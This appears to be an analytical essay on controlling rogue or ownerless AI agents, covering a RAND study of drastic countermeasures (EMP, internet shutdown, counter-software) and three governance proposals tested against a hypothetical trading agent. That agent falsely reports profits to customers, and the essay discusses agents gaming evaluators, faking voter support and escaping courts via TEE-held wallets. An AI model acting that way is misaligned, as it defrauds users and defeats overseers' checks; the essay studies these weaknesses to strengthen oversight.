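All of this could fail, and an AI that threatens human survival could spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three things the United States might be able to do quickly and alone in that case.

The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A data centre's walls might protect the computers inside, but the pulses would badly damage the power grids people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

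Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts it would work. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. If all 13 went down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could simply use the numerical addresses. Disconnecting the physical network would be even harder, because it has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Hospitals, banks and power companies would suffer during the shutdown. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet.

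The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. Both are speculative, and either could get out of control, leaving defenders with two self-copying programs to remove.

These measures might make sense only against an AI that could kill a large part of humanity. Using them on a slow network of TV boxes would do far more damage than the boxes could. Even against such an AI, Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing on a joint response beforehand.

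Governments might not know whom to talk to. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acted as senior American security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because that would shape how they dealt with other countries. If the agents had no owner, each government would have to convince the others that it hadn't sent them.

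Vermeer suggests that officials who can identify specific targets would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. That would cause much less damage than a nuclear pulse, but someone would first have to find out where the copies were running.

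## Three proposals for agents that no one owns: protocol rules, legal entities and community control

Cutting off a region's electricity is far too drastic a response to one dishonest agent. Researchers have proposed three gentler ways to control agents that no one owns. The first is to build limits into the networks the agents use. The second is to give each agent a legal identity and assets that a court can seize. The third is to let the people an agent affects decide how much computing power it gets.

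Suppose an anonymous programmer launches an agent that trades customers' cryptocurrency for a fee. The agent rents its own machines, the only key to its wallet is inside a TEE, and the programmer kept no way to override it. After a year of trading honestly, it makes some bad trades. Its hundred customers believe they have $3 million between them, but only $1 million is left. The agent reports false profits, attracts new deposits and uses them to pay anyone who asks to withdraw.

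### Rules an agent cannot break

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong argue for building limits into networks. They say that policy needs someone who can understand and obey it, and that even a duty to design software for privacy works by instructing a developer. The trading agent's programmer is anonymous, so nobody can instruct them, and they couldn't change the agent anyway.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the design of the physical or digital place where people act. To slow drivers outside a school, a town can fine them, neighbours can criticise them, and insurers can charge them more, but a speed bump slows them whether or not they know the law. Hu and Rong argue that architecture is the only one of the four that works directly on an ownerless agent. Courts can't find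 the person behind it, it has no social standing to lose, and prices influence it only if somebody has built the right incentives into the network.

This underrates the law. American sanctions greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, because many of the people and companies around it obeyed. The trading agent also depends on customers, exchanges and hosts who can obey a law.

Hu and Rong also draw on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which govern something people could do anyway, such as parking on a pavement, and constitutive rules, which create the activity itself. A chess player who slides a bishop straight forward hasn't made a chess move, because the rules define what a bishop's move is. Hu and Rong want rules for agents to work more like the rules of chess. A blockchain can reject a payment that doesn't meet its conditions, so the payment never happens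 and nobody has to be punished for it.

Two draft standards for Ethereum are attempts to govern agents through protocol rules. ERC-8004 sets up public registers of agents' identities, ratings and checks on their work. An agent that doesn't register can't build up a rating or appear in the listings. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. Developers can add further conditions, such as refusing payments to any agent with a low rating. As of May 2026, neither standard was mature or widely used.

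If the trading agent had to use both, an evaluator could compare the balances it reports with the money in its wallet, which anyone can see on the public ledger. The evaluator would find $1 million where there should be $3 million and refuse to release the agent's fee. The agent's rating would fall, and the escrow contract would stop accepting new deposits, so the fraud would soon collapse without anyone having to find the programmer. But the agent would still control the remaining $1 million.

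All of this depends on what the evaluator checks. If it checks only that customers can withdraw their money, the agent will pass every test until the money runs out. The evaluator might also take bribes, or be a program that the agent's programmer also wrote.

### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

Unlike a building code, the rules of a blockchain may not have an elected government behind them. Hu and Rong regard this as the central ethical problem with their proposal, and set four conditions that a protocol should meet. The last column applies these conditions to the escrow.

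| Condition | What it requires | Example for the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People with a recognised right to do so authorise the rules | Customers have a say in who may act as an evaluator |
| Contestability | People can challenge, revise and override the rules | An honest agent can appeal against an unfair rating |
| Transparency | The designers explain their values and trade-offs in plain language, as well as publishing the code | A customer can find out that the evaluator checks the wallet but not the quality of the trades |
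| Non-domination | Nobody gains arbitrary power over others through the protocol | No single company can rate, evaluate and exclude every agent |

Hu and Rong say that no existing proposal fully meets these conditions. Voting with tokens favours the rich, and few people take part. They suggest looking at the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources, though they note that blockchain projects tend to drift back towards control by a few.

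Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Hu and Rong expect power to pass to the makers of TEEs, the main developers of each blockchain and the bodies that certify hardware, who are often less accountable to the public than a regulator is. Governments could then regulate these groups, which Hu and Rong accept and describe as policy moving upstream. This makes their proposal more practical, because a government can find and fine a chip maker, but also closer to ordinary regulation than the contrast between policy and protocol suggests.

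The trading agent could also move to a blockchain with no escrow rule, as many Bitcoin miners left China after it banned mining in 2021. Hu and Rong reply that it is easier to coordinate relatively few network builders than countless anonymous operators. That is true, but the agent needs only one network that lets it in, and networks earn fees from the agents they attract. The need for customers might hold it back more. If popular wallets dealt only with networks that used the escrow, the agent would lose many customers by leaving, though people chasing high returns may follow it.

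The most serious difficulty is that nobody can correct a flaw in a rule that can't be changed. Suppose an immutable escrow contract names one rating company as its evaluator, and criminals later buy that company. They could release customers' money to any fraud, and nobody could replace them as evaluator. But if the contract can be changed, whoever controls the changes can remove the protection. In 2023 an attacker briefly held a majority of the votes in Tornado Cash's DAO, and could have done far more harm if those votes had controlled the pools of users' deposits.

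Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless people renew it. A compulsory delay before any change takes effect would also help by letting customers withdraw before a bad change, but it would slow urgent repairs. Even with these safeguards, the designers have to anticipate problems before the system is running, when they know least about how people will abuse it.

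### Giving an agent assets to lose

The escrow could stop new money from reaching the fraud, but the customers would still be missing $2 million, and to recover it they need somebody to sue. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give such agents a limited legal personality. A court could then fine an agent or order it to stop, and regulators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money that a third party holds in case the agent does harm. The agent would have no human-like rights. It would be treated as a legal person because claims for compensation need a stable target with assets.

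If a bank had held a $500,000 bond for the trading agent, the customers would get back 25 cents for each dollar they lost. Insurance could cover more. An insurer would also have good reason to check the agent's wallet every day, and might refuse to cover an agent it couldn't stop. The insurer could therefore provide some of the detection and control that the programmer left out.

Something like this may already be possible in the United States. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that anyone can give an algorithm legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company (LoPucki, *Algorithmic Entities*). But that arrangement doesn't ensure that the company can pay the people it harms.

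### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. Its "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI systems run. The founders have to disclose who owns the company, and a sale takes effect only when it appears in a public record. The company gets a digital key that anyone can verify in a public registry. An AI manager uses the key to spend the company's money and sign its contracts, and can give helpers weaker keys, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI does with one of these keys counts as the company's act, so the company can't blame a rogue helper.

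The A-corp is meant to solve two problems of identity. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the connection between an action and a person, which the credentials in the matplotlib example would provide. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as something that pursues goals and can respond to penalties. They think the law will need both, because owners can't watch everything their agents do.

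Thick identity is the harder problem. If an agent makes seventeen copies of itself and hires helpers built on other companies' models, it is unclear how many agents there are. The A-corp avoids the question by treating whatever controls the company's assets as one agent. Arbel and colleagues expect this to become roughly true over time. Any agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so an AI that holds the company's main key has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that share its goals. AIs with different goals will waste the assets, and the company will fail.

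That argument shows at most that the surviving companies will be well organised, and a well-organised company can still be a fraud. Arbel and colleagues rely on the courts to make fraud unprofitable by taking the company's assets. This should deter an agent with plenty to lose. But the trading agent owes $3 million and has only $1 million, so it has little more to lose by carrying on, and a lucky bet with customers' money might save it. Human traders in this position often make such bets. A regulator would therefore have to step in while the company could still pay its debts, as bank regulators try to do.

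Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some agents will present false ones. Some businesses want anonymous partners, and others would rather not ask who they are dealing with. So the law would eventually have to require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A narrower version would cover only areas such as finance and health care.

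An A-corp must have a human owner, so the scheme would mainly make it hard for ownerless agents to do business, rather than govern them. Under a mandatory scheme, the programmer would have had to register as the owner or find someone else to do it. The customers could then sue the company, a court could freeze its bank account, and the registry could cancel its key. If the programmer had launched the agent without registering, law-abiding exchanges and cloud companies would refuse to serve it.

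Hu and Rong object that this makes someone responsible for the agent without giving them control over it. They compare the owners to what Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest an automated system who takes the blame for something they barely control. The objection holds if the company's money is in a wallet that only the TEE can open, since cancelling a key in the registry wouldn't affect that wallet. Arbel and colleagues advise against building A-corps on blockchains, partly for this kind of reason. Their scheme works best when a bank holds the money and will obey a court.

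### Suing the ship

People with maritime claims have long had a way to sue when they can't reach a ship's owner. After a collision, for example, they can sue the ship itself. A court officer seizes it in port, and an owner who wants it back can post a bond and defend the case. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent.

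In one respect this suits the trading agent better than an A-corp does, because nobody has to find an owner. American prosecutors already bring similar cases against cryptocurrency. In 2020 they sued to forfeit about 69,370 bitcoin linked to Silk Road, an illegal online market. But they had the coins by then, because the hacker who stole them had agreed to hand them over.

A court can seize a ship when it comes into port, but a wallet whose only key is in a TEE never has to come within a court's reach. The nearest equivalent of a port is an institution that controls the agent's money, such as an exchange, a stablecoin issuer that can freeze its coins, or a bank that holds a bond. Requiring agents to keep a minimum sum with such an institution would give courts something to seize. Seizing a ship also stops it from sailing, but seizing an agent's money stops the agent only if it has no other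 way to pay for computing.

### When a company becomes a shield

The main risk of legal personality is that people will use it to avoid liability. Suppose a swindler sets up an A-corp with $10,000, lets its agent collect $2 million from customers, and pays most of the money out to a friend. The customers can sue the company, but it has too little left to repay them.

Arbel and colleagues would still give owners limited liability by default, so owners would risk only what they invest. They argue that this would encourage people to register, and that punishing an owner for harm nobody could have prevented deters nothing. But courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, when the owners mix its money with their own or when it is a front for fraud. An owner who orders the agent to cheat is also personally liable, as is someone who carelessly builds a harmful agent.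 Arbel and colleagues would expand these exceptions if experience showed the need.

Qu and colleagues take a similar view. They would let authorities freeze an agent's funds, and anyone who substantially helped to launch the agent or profited from it would remain liable, especially if that person left out required safeguards. This works well against the swindler, because the agent's liability adds to the person's. It doesn't help against a programmer nobody can find. Even when the owner is known, a hundred customers may not be able to afford a lawsuit, so a bond that grew with the agent's deposits would probably protect them better than the right to sue.

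In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes the more basic objection that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. The law has treated companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers as persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has human owners, but an AI does the officeholder's job.

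At the end of May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", which could do business through AI without any employees. They would be liable for harm their systems caused, but only up to the value of the company's assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that this kind of corporate personality would hand AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues support the idea of automated companies, but in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) they object that the bill has no registry of keys and doesn't require owners to identify themselves, so victims may not be able to tell which company's agent harmed them.

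Accounts differ on how much human involvement the original bill required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each company would need a human administrator. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill allowed boards of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August the governing party's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, said the party would change the bill to require responsible humans. That would meet part of Rajagopalan's objection if the law also required that these people be able to stop the company's agents.

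### Letting affected people vote on an agent's computing

Courts act after someone has complained. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for the people an agent affects to decide regularly whether it may keep running. Each of them has a budget in a special currency. In every period, they can spend some of it on authorising the agent or on halting it. The mechanism measures the support on each side by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total:

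S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

This gives more weight to the number of people than to how much they spend. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 in total, but they win because their score is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36.

The agent runs only if it is within limits that safety evaluators have certified, its supporters reach a minimum score, and their score exceeds the objectors' by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent can be higher than the margin for letting it continue, which keeps it from switching on and off after every small change in opinion. More support gives the agent more computing power, up to a limit that voting can't raise.

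If the vote succeeds, the agent gets a digitally signed licence that names the model, its computing budget and an expiry date. A special chip checks the licence without an internet connection and stops the agent when the budget or the time runs out. It works like a timer that shuts an agent down unless its owner renews it, except that a group decides whether to renew. Such chips are still prototypes. Whoever holds the signing key has the final say, so Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among several representatives or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent.

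The party that deploys the agent also posts a bond. In return, its liability can't exceed the bond as long as the agent stays within the authorised limits. Chandra and colleagues think a regulator might require such a scheme for some agents, or a cooperative might choose it because its members want control. They don't expect companies to adopt it for commercial reasons.

### An agent that persuades its voters

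Chandra and colleagues say the scheme works best for an agent that serves a definite community, takes mostly reversible actions and produces results that someone can check. Their strong candidates include agents that allocate electricity on a local grid, share out scientific computing or manage a DAO's money. They rule out general-purpose chatbots, which have no definite community; personal assistants, which serve one person; weapons, whose effects can't be undone; and adversarial trading agents, which have no legitimate group to vote on them.

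That seems to exclude the trading agent, which has no deployer to post a bond either. But suppose its hundred customers had set it up as an investment club, on chips that need a licence. Each contributes 1 to authorise it, for a score of 100² = 10,000. After the fraud is discovered, 60 of them switch to opposing the agent. The objectors now score 60² = 3,600 and the supporters 40² = 1,600, so the agent's licence isn't renewed.

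The result is different if only ten members discover the fraud. If each of them contributes 4 towards halting the agent, they score (10 × 2)² = 400 against 90² = 8,100. They would need to contribute 81 each to tie. The formula is designed to stop one rich objector from shutting down a popular agent, but it also makes it hard for a few well-informed people to shut down a fraudulent one when most voters believe its false reports.

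The compensation rule also works badly for fraud. If an audit or a similar process confirms that the agent did harm, the bond goes only to harmed people who had contributed to halting it. Most victims of an investment fraud trust it until the end, so they would get nothing. If the agent wins a vote, the objectors' contributions go toward running and overseeing it. An investment club would need to change both rules.

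Fake voters are another danger. A person who contributes 36 from one account scores 36, but the same person contributing 1 from each of 36 accounts scores 1,296. Chandra and colleagues assume that someone else has already verified that each voter is a different human. Even then, an agent with money could pay real people to vote for it.

Chandra and colleagues regard this kind of manipulation as the most important unsolved problem with their scheme. An agent could persuade its voters, create the appearance of popular support, or behave well long enough to earn their trust. Investment frauds commonly earn trust by paying early customers generously. Chandra and colleagues would base compensation on audited results instead of opinion, but the audit comes after the vote. Their proof that broad support decides the outcome assumes that everyone's gains and losses from the agent are common knowledge,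 which isn't the case when people don't know they have been cheated.

### Which steps each proposal supplies

The table compares what each proposal could do about the trading agent if its programmer or customers had adopted it from the start.

| Step | Protocol rules | Legal entity with a bond | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fraud | An evaluator, if it checks the wallet | An insurer or auditor, if the law requires one | The customers, if they don't believe the false reports |
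| Trace it | To a registered agent, though not necessarily to a person | To a company and its owners | To a licensed agent and whoever deployed it |
| Decide what to do | Whoever wrote the rules decided in advance | A court or regulator | The customers, by vote |
| Carry out the decision | The network blocks payments, but the agent keeps running | Banks freeze the company's money, and the registry cancels its key | The chip stops the agent when its licence expires |
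| Repair the harm | Customers get back any money still in escrow | The company's assets, the bond or an insurer pays | The bond pays those who voted to halt the agent |

Of the three proposals, only community control stops the program directly, but it may have to wait for a voting period to end. An escrow can block a payment at once. A legal entity is slower than an escrow but much better at compensating people, because it can have money set aside before anything goes wrong. The proposals could also be combined. For example, an escrow contract could accept deposits only for agents with a large enough bond.

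Detecting the fraud is the weakest point of all three proposals. The ledger is public, so one suspicious customer with the agent's wallet address could discover that $2 million was missing, but none of the proposals guarantees that anyone will look. A regulator could do more about this gap than about most of the agent's other faults, by paying someone to compare what such agents report with what they hold.

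None of the proposals would do much about an agent already running on ordinary chips with its own wallet, because it never joined the protocol, has no registered owner and needs no licence. But the trading agent needs new deposits to pay the customers who leave, so a public warning that the money is missing might end the fraud within days. The customers who withdrew first would get most of what was left, though.
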